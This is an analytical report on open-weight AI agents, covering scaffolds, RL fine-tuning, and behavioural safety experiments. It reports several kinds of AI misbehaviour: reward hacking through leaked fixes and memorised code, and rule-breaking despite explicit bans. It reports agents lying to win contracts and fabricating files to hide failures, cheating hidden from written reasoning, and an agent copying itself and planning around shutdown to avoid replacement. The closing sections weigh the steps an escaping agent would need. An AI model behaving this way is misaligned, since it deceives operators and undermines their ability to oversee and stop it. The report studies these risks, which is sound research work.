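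Researchers disagree about how much such methods can improve a small model. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) combined longer reasoning with search in a 32-billion-parameter model and concluded that the model could match or surpass much larger ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that when tests let some wrong programs through, a weak model cannot match a sufficiently strong one, however many attempts it makes. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that point the harm from accepting wrong answers outweighed the benefit of more attempts.

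The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because extra computation can help a small model outperform some larger models but not all of them. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling also depends on the tests, so a better verifier raises it.

### Which comparison supports the claim?

The claim that scaffolds offset weaker models can refer to several comparisons. The easiest one to satisfy is between the same open model's performance before and after its scaffold is improved. Mingbird and *SWE-World* both show large gains of this kind, but neither result shows how the open model compares with a closed one.

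A more ambitious claim is that an open model with scaffolding or extra computation can match a closed model without them, though closed models benefit from extra computation too. The agent in *SWE-World* solves 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% with eight. With eight attempts, it would beat a hypothetical closed model that solves 65% in one. That is useful to an operator who can't or won't use a closed model, but the closed model could also have eight attempts. In Lyptus Research's tests, a larger token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon.

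Security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo found that a good scaffold closes most of the gap between open-weight and closed models in vulnerability research. This is encouraging for defenders who need to run a model privately, but a closed model might pull ahead again with an equally good scaffold. Testing that would require giving both models the same scaffold and budget.

### An agent built for a closed model

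Even when every model runs in the same scaffold, the scaffold may favour the models it was built around. In *Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement in the Exoskeleton agent*, Salikhov (2026) took an agent he had built around two small OpenAI models and replaced them with open-weight ones. He left the agent's design and tools unchanged, apart from settings that some hosts needed. The test, from the benchmark organiser BitGN, has 100 tasks in a simulated online shop, such as processing refunds and detecting fraud. The table shows the original agent and five of the open-weight replacements.

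| Model | Average score | Time per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.4 nano | 0.907 | 56 minutes | $1.18 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 0.868 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $2.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.854 | 3 hours 35 minutes | about $10.80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.825 | 1 hour 54 minutes | $1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.615 | 3 hours 38 minutes | $3.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.553 | 50 minutes | $0.82 |

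None of the open-weight models matched the original pair, even though OpenAI sells both as small, cheap models. In most failed tasks, the open models found the right records and then made a mistake at the end. They gave the answer in the wrong format, cited an extra record, or reported a refund they had never made.

Salikhov had tuned the scaffold to catch GPT-5.4 mini's typical mistakes, and each open model made different ones. He expects that retuning the scaffold could bring another model to the same level, though not always at the same cost or speed. That seems plausible for formatting errors, which ordinary code can correct. But he didn't test retuning, so the results show only that the open models performed worse without it.

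Allowing more steps was a poor substitute for retuning. Raising DeepSeek's limit from 8 steps to 15 increased its score only from 0.608 to 0.621, while the cost rose from $2.60 to $3.89. The model often used the extra steps to keep searching instead of finishing the task.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that the typical failures depended on the scaffold rather than the model. OpenCode, for example, tended to produce idle loops and timeouts with both models. Their result seems to contradict Salikhov's, but Salikhov varied the model and kept the scaffold fixed, while Vats and Golev mainly varied the scaffold, so each study was best suited to find the effect it reported. An operator who changes either the model or the scaffold can expect new kinds of errors.

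### The same scaffold and budget

Three other tests used scaffolds that nobody had tuned to any of the closed models. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested the models on financial research questions in an open-source scaffold. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on turning reports about cyberattacks into detection rules. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks and ran nine models on them in the Terminus-2 scaffold.

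| Test | Leading open-weight model | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| *FrontierFinance* | Kimi K3: 46.4%, $0.90 per question | Claude Fable 5: 49.2%, $4.06 per question |
| Garg and colleagues, 50 tasks | GLM-5.3-flash: 0.74, $2 in total | Grok 4.6: 0.71, $28 in total |
| Shi and colleagues, 82 tasks | GLM-5.2: 9.8%, $52 in total | GPT-5.5: 19.5%, $155 in total |

The open-weight models were competitive on the finance questions and the detection rules, and much cheaper. GLM-5.3-flash's lead is uncertain, since another run of the same model scored 0.703. Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open and closed models perform equally well. Their test left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest closed models available by then.

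The message limit affected that result. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out scores zero even if it has completed most of the work. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it ran out on none, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The higher limit helped because the original one had been interrupting useful work, whereas in Salikhov's test most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's extra steps were aimless.

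On Shi and colleagues' harder tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and GLM-5.2 solved 8. With one run each, some of that difference could be chance. But all five open-weight models scored below GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Better scaffolds then widened the gap. GPT-5.5 rose from 19.5% to 28.0% in OpenAI's own Codex, while GLM-5.2 fell from 9.8% to 8.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers of closed models can design a model and a scaffold to work together, and an operator who uses the scaffold with a different model doesn't necessarily get the same benefit.

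Shi and colleagues also compared the effects of the model and the scaffold, using eight closed models on 54 benchmarks. The difference between the best and worst model was about five times as large as the difference between the best and worst scaffold. *FrontierFinance*, by contrast, reports that the scaffold matters more than the model. The result depends on which models and scaffolds a test includes. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large difference between models was to be expected.

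A low price per attempt doesn't necessarily make up for a lower success rate. In Terminus-2, GLM-5.2 cost about $6.50 per solved task and GPT-5.5 about $9.70. In Codex, GPT-5.5's cost fell to about $7.70 per solved task, and GLM-5.2's cost advantage nearly disappeared. GPT-5.5 also solved almost three times as many tasks there. An operator could run GLM-5.2 three times for the price of one GPT-5.5 run, but would still need a verifier to choose among the results. The extra runs also wouldn't help with tasks that GLM-5.2 never solves.

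A fully local operator doesn't pay these hosted prices, so extra attempts mainly use time and electricity. Running several attempts at once saves time, but each needs its own key-value cache, and a gaming card may not have enough memory left for a second cache.

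## Experiments with reinforcement learning outside developer labs

An operator who has a model's weights can change the model itself as well as its scaffold. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks, then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Groups outside the big developers have used RL to nearly double an open-weight model's success rate at software repair. Gains on other tasks have been much smaller, and an agent can learn to cheat if the verifier scoring its attempts is flawed.

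### The training loop

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of good work, while RL needs only tasks and a way to score attempts at them. *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how Together AI and the research group Agentica used RL to train a coding agent.

1. The trainers choose a downloaded model, in this case Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.
2. They build an environment for each task. DeepSWE had about 4,500 real software problems, each with a copy of the project's files, a terminal, and tools for searching and editing. The verifier was a selection of the project's own tests.
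3. The agent makes many attempts. DeepSWE worked on 64 tasks at a time and tried each one eight times, so 512 isolated copies of the environments ran at once. Attempts at the same task differ because the runner picks each token partly at random.
4. The verifier scores each attempt. A repair that passed the tests within five minutes earned 1, and anything else earned 0.
5. The training program changes the weights so that the model's tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. It skips the text that came from tools, since the model didn't write it.

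The updated model then starts on the next batch. DeepSWE's score rose over about 200 of these steps, or roughly 100,000 attempts.

A single score for a whole attempt doesn't separate useful actions from useless ones. If an agent fixes a bug in its first ten actions, then changes unrelated files and still passes the tests, training reinforces the unnecessary changes too. Together AI found that such habits could build up until training collapsed, so it excluded any attempt that ended because the agent ran out of time, steps or context. The agent could then earn a reward only by deliberately submitting its work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found no benefit from excluding overlong attempts in small trials and kept them in, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

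### How GRPO compares attempts

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. If *r* is an attempt's reward, *m* the group's mean reward and *s* its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Suppose an agent tries eight times to repair the calendar program from the first section, and two attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The training program therefore pushes the model strongly towards each success and more gently away from each failure.

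| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The starting model must therefore succeed sometimes. Together AI saw little improvement with two other collections of tasks, where the agent often failed every attempt.

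Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, trained the same Qwen model and dealt with this problem by improving the scaffold. With only a command line, the agent could leave 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch unsolved. The researchers added a better tool for searching code, and hints that appeared when the agent made an invalid tool call or was about to run out of steps. In the final test, the agent performed about as well without the search tool as with it, so some of the tool's benefit was now in the weights.

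Several groups have dropped the division by *s*. The division gives extra influence to tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, and it can magnify trivial differences. Suppose all eight repairs are correct, but a small penalty for length gives four of them a reward of 0.99 instead of 1. The standard deviation *s* is then 0.005, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four repairs had worked and four had failed. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

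### Adapters and the cost of long attempts

Training every weight in a model takes a lot of memory, because the training program must store several extra numbers for each one. An adapter avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of new parameters. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices with a width of 128 have about 1 million in total, or 6% as many. Cao and colleagues used adapters of this width to train an 8-billion-parameter model to read long documents in pieces while keeping notes.

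But an adapter does little to reduce the hardware time spent running attempts, which is usually more than the updates take. The full model still has to generate every attempt one token at a time and wait for its tools, whereas the update can process a finished attempt's tokens in parallel. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the start-up Prime Intellect in which 44 machines generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. Each machine had eight Nvidia H200 chips. One step covered 256 tasks with 16 attempts each and took about 25 minutes.

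Attempts also vary in length, so chips can sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. Senghaas and colleagues started a new group of attempts whenever one finished, and updated the model's weights while other attempts were still running. Without those mid-attempt updates, a step took more than twice as long. Cao and colleagues generated text for some attempts while preparing the environments or running the tests for others, which made this stage 1.55 times faster.

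*INTELLECT-2* (2025), an earlier Prime Intellect project, generated the model's attempts at tasks on scattered computers that the organisers did not have to trust, and computed updates to the model on trusted central machines.

Cao and colleagues used 4,601 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for 125 steps, or 64,000 attempts, which is a little over four chip-minutes per attempt. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $14,000, which is too much for most individuals but within reach of a university group or small company. Smaller experiments need less computing. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 80 steps of 128 attempts, about 10,000 in all, and repeated each run three times.

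Cao and colleagues published their weights, so someone who only wants to use the agent doesn't have to pay for training. A 32-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits fits on a gaming graphics card.

### What the training runs achieved

The table shows three of the best-documented runs. The first two started from the same model and used about 4,500 tasks from the same collection.

| Trained by | Starting model | Computing | Test | Comparison score | Score after training |
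|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI and Agentica | Qwen3-32B | about 9,200 H100-hours | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 4,601 H100-hours | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Senghaas and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air (base version) | 512 H200 chips over two months | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 61.5% | 69.3% |

In the first two rows, the comparison score is the starting model's score. DeepSWE has the higher final score, but the two groups used different scaffolds. When Cao and colleagues ran both agents in the same simple scaffold, DeepSWE scored 36.4% and their agent scored 39.4%, using half as much computing.

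The third row compares Prime Intellect's model with Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air. Prime Intellect started from the base version, before Z.ai's final training, and beat Z.ai's result on all six benchmarks it reported. This is impressive for a start-up, though its run used computing on a different scale from the other two. Prime Intellect also gave its model supervised fine-tuning before RL, so the gains can't all be attributed to RL. The training included web research and software repair, but the six benchmarks cover mathematics, programming problems, science and general knowledge, so they don't measure how much the model improved as an agent.

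Later work reached higher scores. *SWE-Master* (2026) combined supervised fine-tuning with RL and reached 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32-billion-parameter model. In 2025, Together AI had tried a similar combination, first training Qwen3-32B on attempts by Claude models (a form of distillation), but 100 steps of RL then brought no improvement. The quality of the examples or the details of the method probably matter a lot, since the order of training does not fully explain the difference.

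Cursor started from a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. It trained the model further on code and then applied RL in copies of the coding sessions its customers have. The result, Composer 2, scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which Cursor considered comparable to the best systems at the time. Cursor serves Composer 2 to its own users, which shows that a company can turn a downloaded model into a product whose use the provider can see.

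These runs greatly improved their starting models, but it is less clear that they advanced open-weight agents as a whole. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, with no outside training, scored 45.0% in the same simple scaffold where Cao and colleagues' agent scored 39.4%. An operator who wanted a local coding agent in late 2025 would have done better to download Alibaba's model. Outside training makes more sense for an unusual task that no developer has trained for.

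#### New abilities or better odds?

RL might only make a model more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes. If so, an operator with a good verifier could get the same benefit by running the original model several times. Researchers test this by comparing the average success rate with the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If training raises the average but not that chance, the model has become more reliable but cannot solve anything new.

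Cursor reports that both measures rose throughout Composer 2's training, and concludes that the model learned to reach solutions it previously had not. Its RL run was very large, so the result may not hold for a short run on a small model. Even if RL only made a model more reliable, that would still help an operator, because many tasks have no verifier after training.

### Do the gains transfer to other tasks?

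Cao and colleagues trained their agent only on software repair and then tested it on three other kinds of work.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (the trained kind of task) | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 13.75% | 16.25% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching documents) | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 15.8% | 17.0% |

Their description of this as effective generalisation seems generous. The gain on Terminal-Bench is two extra tasks out of 80. The gains on the other two tests are about ten tasks each out of more than 800, which chance could easily produce. Still, all three scores rose, and the agent searched more often on BrowseComp-Plus, as it had learned to do during training. Some transfer is therefore likely, but it is about a tenth the size of the gain on the trained task.

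An experiment with desktop software went worse. Cao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a virtual computer. Its reward on those tasks rose steadily, but its score on other tasks barely changed. With so few training tasks, the model may have learned solutions specific to them.

A lenient verifier can also exaggerate a gain. In a third experiment, the same group trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer hard questions by searching the web, and used a model to verify its answers. The share of answers this verifier accepted rose from 12.6% to 18.8%, while the share accepted by a stricter judge rose from 9.2% to between 10.2% and 11.0%. Most of the apparent improvement was in answers that only the lenient verifier accepted.

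### When the agent learns to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. RL reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, whether it is a trick or a real solution.

Software environments are especially prone to this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that trainers usually build them by copying a public project and restoring it to a date before someone fixed a bug. If they do this carelessly, the fix remains in the project's history, where an agent can look it up. In early experiments in *Maco-RL* (2026), some agents found fixes this way, and others copied the missing code from leftover duplicates of the project. The trainers removed the history and the duplicates, and protected the test files from changes.

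The habit of cheating can carry over to tasks that were not part of the training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution could not pass. The model cheated on 3% of these problems before training and 38% afterwards. Its cheating rose only slightly on short written tasks very unlike those in training, so the habit, like the useful skills, transferred best to similar work.

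In *Countdown-Code* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and RL on one narrow puzzle raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of cheating on a standard programming test from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B reached 17% after the same training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that, after fine-tuning on a set of known tricks, Qwen models used new tricks more often only when asked to, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so whether or not they were asked.

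Teaching a model good rules beforehand gives limited protection against cheating. Khursheed and colleagues first trained some copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when the trainers kept rewarding them for following the principles. They cheated less than the original model on the short written tasks, but models acting as monitors caught a smaller share of their coding hacks than of the original model's, which is a problem for any operator who relies on a monitor.

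A better safeguard is to keep a stricter verifier that plays no part in the rewards. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a leaky verifier to reward four small open models and a strict one only to audit the results. If the share of attempts that pass the leaky verifier rises while the share that pass the strict one does not, the agent is learning to cheat. An operator training a model at home can make the same comparison, provided the strict verifier catches the tricks.

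### Broader misbehaviour after narrow training

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on code may also behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported this effect in its own models in 2025, but outsiders could not inspect those models or the training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from gpt-oss.

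Researchers put three weaknesses in a set of programming environments and trained two Olmo models and two gpt-oss models in them. In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 invented articles and papers before reinforcement learning began. Both Olmo models then learned to exploit them, but neither gpt-oss model did.

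To measure broader misbehaviour, they averaged the results of six tests, with these results for the Olmo models that had read the documents and learned to cheat:

| Model and run | Average rate of misbehaviour | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

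The test about framing a colleague accounts for most of the highest average, which came from the first run and would be about 2.4% without that test. As controls, Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same environments with the weaknesses removed. Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse than its control, but the result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had also become more prone to misbehave. In a version that combined the documents with the instructions, gpt-oss-120b misbehaved less after training than its comparison models did.

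So the training consistently led to cheating but only sometimes to broader misbehaviour. The documents may also have caused some of the harm, since exposure to them made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b behave worse before any RL. Documents that present reward hacking as acceptable don't seem to help either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 of them and concluded that they did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to cheat.

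Golechha and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models write before they act, which operators often read to monitor an agent. In runs with a high penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a model more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated without mentioning it. This seemingly sensible precaution could therefore make the agent's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

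Training can cause side effects even when it doesn't reward cheating. During RL, Cursor's model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The company added rewards to correct these behaviors. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, and *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that even harmless-looking agent data can weaken them.

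An operator who checks only a model's general knowledge could easily miss such damage. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested models after supervised fine-tuning on several sets of agent data, including an ordinary collection of tool-use examples. All the models got worse by similar amounts on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, but their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall.

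### Hosted training services

An operator without enough hardware can send the training to a hosted service. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers design their own training and runs it on Tinker's machines. Cao and colleagues used it for their document-reading agent.

With a service like this, an outside party can again see some of what the operator is doing. Cao and colleagues' software sends the model's prompts, its responses and the rewards to whichever training system it uses, so a hosted service would have a record of what the agent attempted and which attempts the operator rewarded. The provider could refuse the job or close the account. The operator can still run the environment and the verifier on their own machines, where the service can't inspect them.

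This visibility ends when the operator downloads the trained weights or adapter and runs the agent locally. Even a complete record of the training may be little help in predicting later use, since the operator can give an agent trained to repair ordinary software any other task. Operators who train on their own hardware or on rented servers avoid the service altogether.

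## What behavioural experiments find about misalignment in open-weight agents

Open-weight agents can misbehave as released, without further training. In tests, they have broken explicit rules, lied to win business, hidden failures and, in one case, copied themselves to another computing environment. Closed models also lied and hid failures when researchers put them in the same situations, so there is little evidence that open-weight agents are more misaligned than closed ones.

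### GLM-5.3 and the ban on memorised code

In October 2026, Irregular published its tests of GLM-5.3, which used the weights Z.ai had officially released. Besides the 13 simulated attacks described earlier, Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. Models train on a lot of public code, so a model may find a planted flaw by remembering the original program and noticing what has changed.

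Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Using memorised code broke no rule in those tests. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the share of successes that depended on memorised code is probably below 80%. Cutting off internet access wouldn't prevent the model from using this code, because it is stored in the weights. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code.

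In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, because the model produced the expected answer by bypassing a central constraint of the test. Alternatively, GLM-5.3 may not have been able to reliably distinguish code it remembered from code it had worked out. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, for example if the model noted that a passage came from memory and then used it anyway. Irregular advises operators to monitor an agent's reasoning alongside its actions and results. But in AISI's reward-hacking experiments, some models cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

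Help Net Security reports neither the number of runs nor the share in which GLM-5.3 broke the rule, so the result shows that the model can ignore an explicit instruction, but not how often it does. It also doesn't show that closed models follow instructions more reliably, since Irregular's observation about them came from tests that allowed models to use memory. A model that had memorised less code would have had fewer chances to break the rule.

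GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks but ignored a limit on how to do its work. An operator who chooses a model because it rarely refuses shouldn't assume it will stay within its permissions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which strayed from its assigned leads in A Security's test, is another example.

Z.ai tried to prevent reward hacking during training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company used agents to build training environments and grade attempts. A grader's verdict counted only if the grader also accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This check catches graders that reward missing work, but a grader could pass it and still reward a correct answer the model reached by breaking a rule. Irregular warns that rewarding such answers would reinforce the rule-breaking. Irregular's results don't show whether this happened to GLM-5.3,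 but they suggest that Z.ai's precautions were incomplete.

### Lying to win contracts and hiding failures

In September 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents on agents built on Chinese models. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters was collecting cases of misbehaviour, so the count is weak evidence of how common it is. Two of the studies are more informative because they tested Chinese and American models in the same scenario.

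In March 2026, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for contracts in a simulation. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. An agent could improve its chances by exaggerating what its product could do.

| Model | Weights | Sessions with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
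| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview | Closed | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Open | 84% |
| Moonshot's Kimi-K2 | Open | 88% |

The American models in the study produced similar results. The Chinese group also included a closed model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, which was no more honest than the two open ones.

A single false claim was enough for a session to count towards these percentages, so they don't mean that most of what the agents wrote was false. If every session contained ten claims, and each claim had an independent 19% chance of being false, about 88% of sessions would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.81¹⁰).

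When the researchers then let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. This can't simply be an increase in the rates in the table, because 84% can rise by at most 16 points and 88% by at most 12, so the researchers must have used a different measure or baseline. The increase is still a concern for operators whose agents keep notes on what worked, since an agent rewarded for winning may learn that lying helps.

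In the other study, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents built on both Chinese and American models guessed answers, substituted sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they had failed. The researchers distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model invents information and presents it as fact, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed or was impossible.

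Outside an experiment, concealment can be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. In Salikhov's simulated shop, some open models reported refunds they had never made, and a reader can't tell from the final message alone whether an agent had evidence that the refund hadn't gone through. A scaffold that checks only whether a file exists won't catch a fabricated one.

### From a staged scenario to ordinary use

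The rate at which an agent misbehaves successfully in ordinary use depends on three things:

- *s*, the share of tasks that create an opportunity or incentive to misbehave
- *t*, the share of those tasks in which the agent tries to misbehave
- *c*, the share of its attempts that succeed

The overall rate is *s* × *t* × *c*. In a staged scenario, researchers create the situation themselves, so *s* is 1. If an agent misbehaves in 88% of staged sessions but the situation arises in only one real task in a thousand, the agent would misbehave in about 0.09% of real tasks, assuming it responds to the situation the same way in both settings.

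For most operators, the study of concealed failures is more relevant than experiments in which an agent tries to avoid being replaced. Broken tools and missing files are common in ordinary agent work, but few agents learn that they are about to be replaced.

Low rates can also mislead if researchers count only successful misbehaviour. Suppose a weak model tries to get around a restriction in 40% of tests and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts, while a stronger model tries in 12% and succeeds in five-sixths. Both break the restriction in 10% of tests, although the weak model tries more than three times as often. If further training improved the weak model's skills without changing how often it tried, it could break the restriction in up to 40% of tests.

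This is a particular problem when comparing open and closed models, because open-weight agents tend to be weaker at long tasks. Researchers can reduce the problem by also counting failed attempts and by testing whether the model can perform the action when instructed to. The bidding study is less vulnerable because writing a false claim takes little skill. Copying a model to another machine takes more skill, so a model that doesn't do it may be unable to.

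Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese cases show the same warning signs as the American ones, but in less capable systems. He didn't consider them particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but expected agents to misbehave more competently as they improved.

### Do open models behave worse, or do developers test them less?

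Developers' safety practices differ more clearly than their models' honesty does. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cybersecurity tasks and biology tasks whose results could be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity benchmark. Z.ai also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, a document that would explain how the developer assesses and limits serious risks.

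CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits. On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models, a somewhat milder result than SaferAI's. The two organisations used different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

But refusals mainly protect against misuse. An agent that helps its operator attack a network is doing what the operator wants, so it isn't misaligned in the sense used here, even if it causes great harm. A model that refuses every harmful request could still fabricate a file when an ordinary task fails. SaferAI's comparison is good evidence that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse than Opus 4.7, but it can't show which model is more likely to deceive its own operator.

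Safeguards also vary among closed developers. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both had universal jailbreaks, and The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them. A universal jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

It is hard to measure whether developers test open models less, because companies can run tests without publishing them. Reuters found that Chinese AI companies do conduct safety tests, but that they disclose less and face less scrutiny than American companies. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Reuters that Chinese companies might not report incidents publicly. But DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system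 had tried to forge user requests.

Developers may test open models less, but outside researchers can examine them more thoroughly. They can test the exact version that operators download and retrain it to see what changes its behaviour, as AISI did, without depending on the developer for access.

Open and closed models were similarly dishonest in the bidding study, and some models of both kinds misbehaved in other tests. This doesn't prove that they are equally aligned, because few studies compare them in the same scenario, and those that do cover a small part of what agents do.

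### An agent that can reach its own weights

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had copied itself into another computing environment. It did so without instruction after finding information that it was going to be replaced. In other tests, the agent devised strategies to survive a shutdown. The researchers controlled the environment throughout. Their experiments also included American and French models.

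A fully local agent could be in a similar position because its weights are ordinary files on a machine its operator controls. If the scaffold lets the agent read and copy those files, it doesn't need to steal them, whereas an agent on a closed model would normally have to break into the provider's systems to get its weights. Agents that a closed developer uses internally may have easier access to their weights, depending on how the developer separates its systems.

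Not all local agents have this access. An operator can run the model under a separate user account or on a separate computer, so the agent can exchange text with the runner but can't read the weight files. This is a sensible precaution, especially if the operator has fine-tuned the model and wants to keep the new weights private. It matters less for an unmodified model, because anyone can already download its weights.

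The danger would be a running agent, with tools and a goal, that no operator could stop. Another copy of an open-weight model's weights isn't dangerous in itself. Anyone can make one, and the file does nothing until someone or something runs it. It also lacks the agent's instructions, notes and history, which the scaffold stores separately.

Such an agent would need several further abilities, which tests have so far shown only in part.

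| Requirement for independent survival | Evidence from open-weight agents |
|---|---|
| Copy itself to another environment | The Qwen agent did this in Fudan's controlled test |
| Gain access to suitable computers | GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, and Kimi K3 completed one undefended network in ten attempts |
| Obtain money or computing power | The Alibaba-linked agent ROME diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but security systems stopped it |
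| Keep running after owners notice it | Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown |

The evidence in this table comes from different models under different conditions. In the attack simulations, people directed the models to attack, so the results measure ability and not whether an agent would attack on its own. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that "the ingredients necessary for an uncontrolled escape are present". That fairly describes some individual abilities, but no agent in the table has combined them.

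Hardware is another obstacle. Even at 4 bits, the weights of Qwen2.5-72B need about 36 GB, slightly more than a gaming card can hold, and GLM-5.3 needs a large server. The open-weight models with the best chance of surviving independently are therefore the hardest to find hardware for. Smaller models could run on far more machines but would be less able to get into them and stay there.

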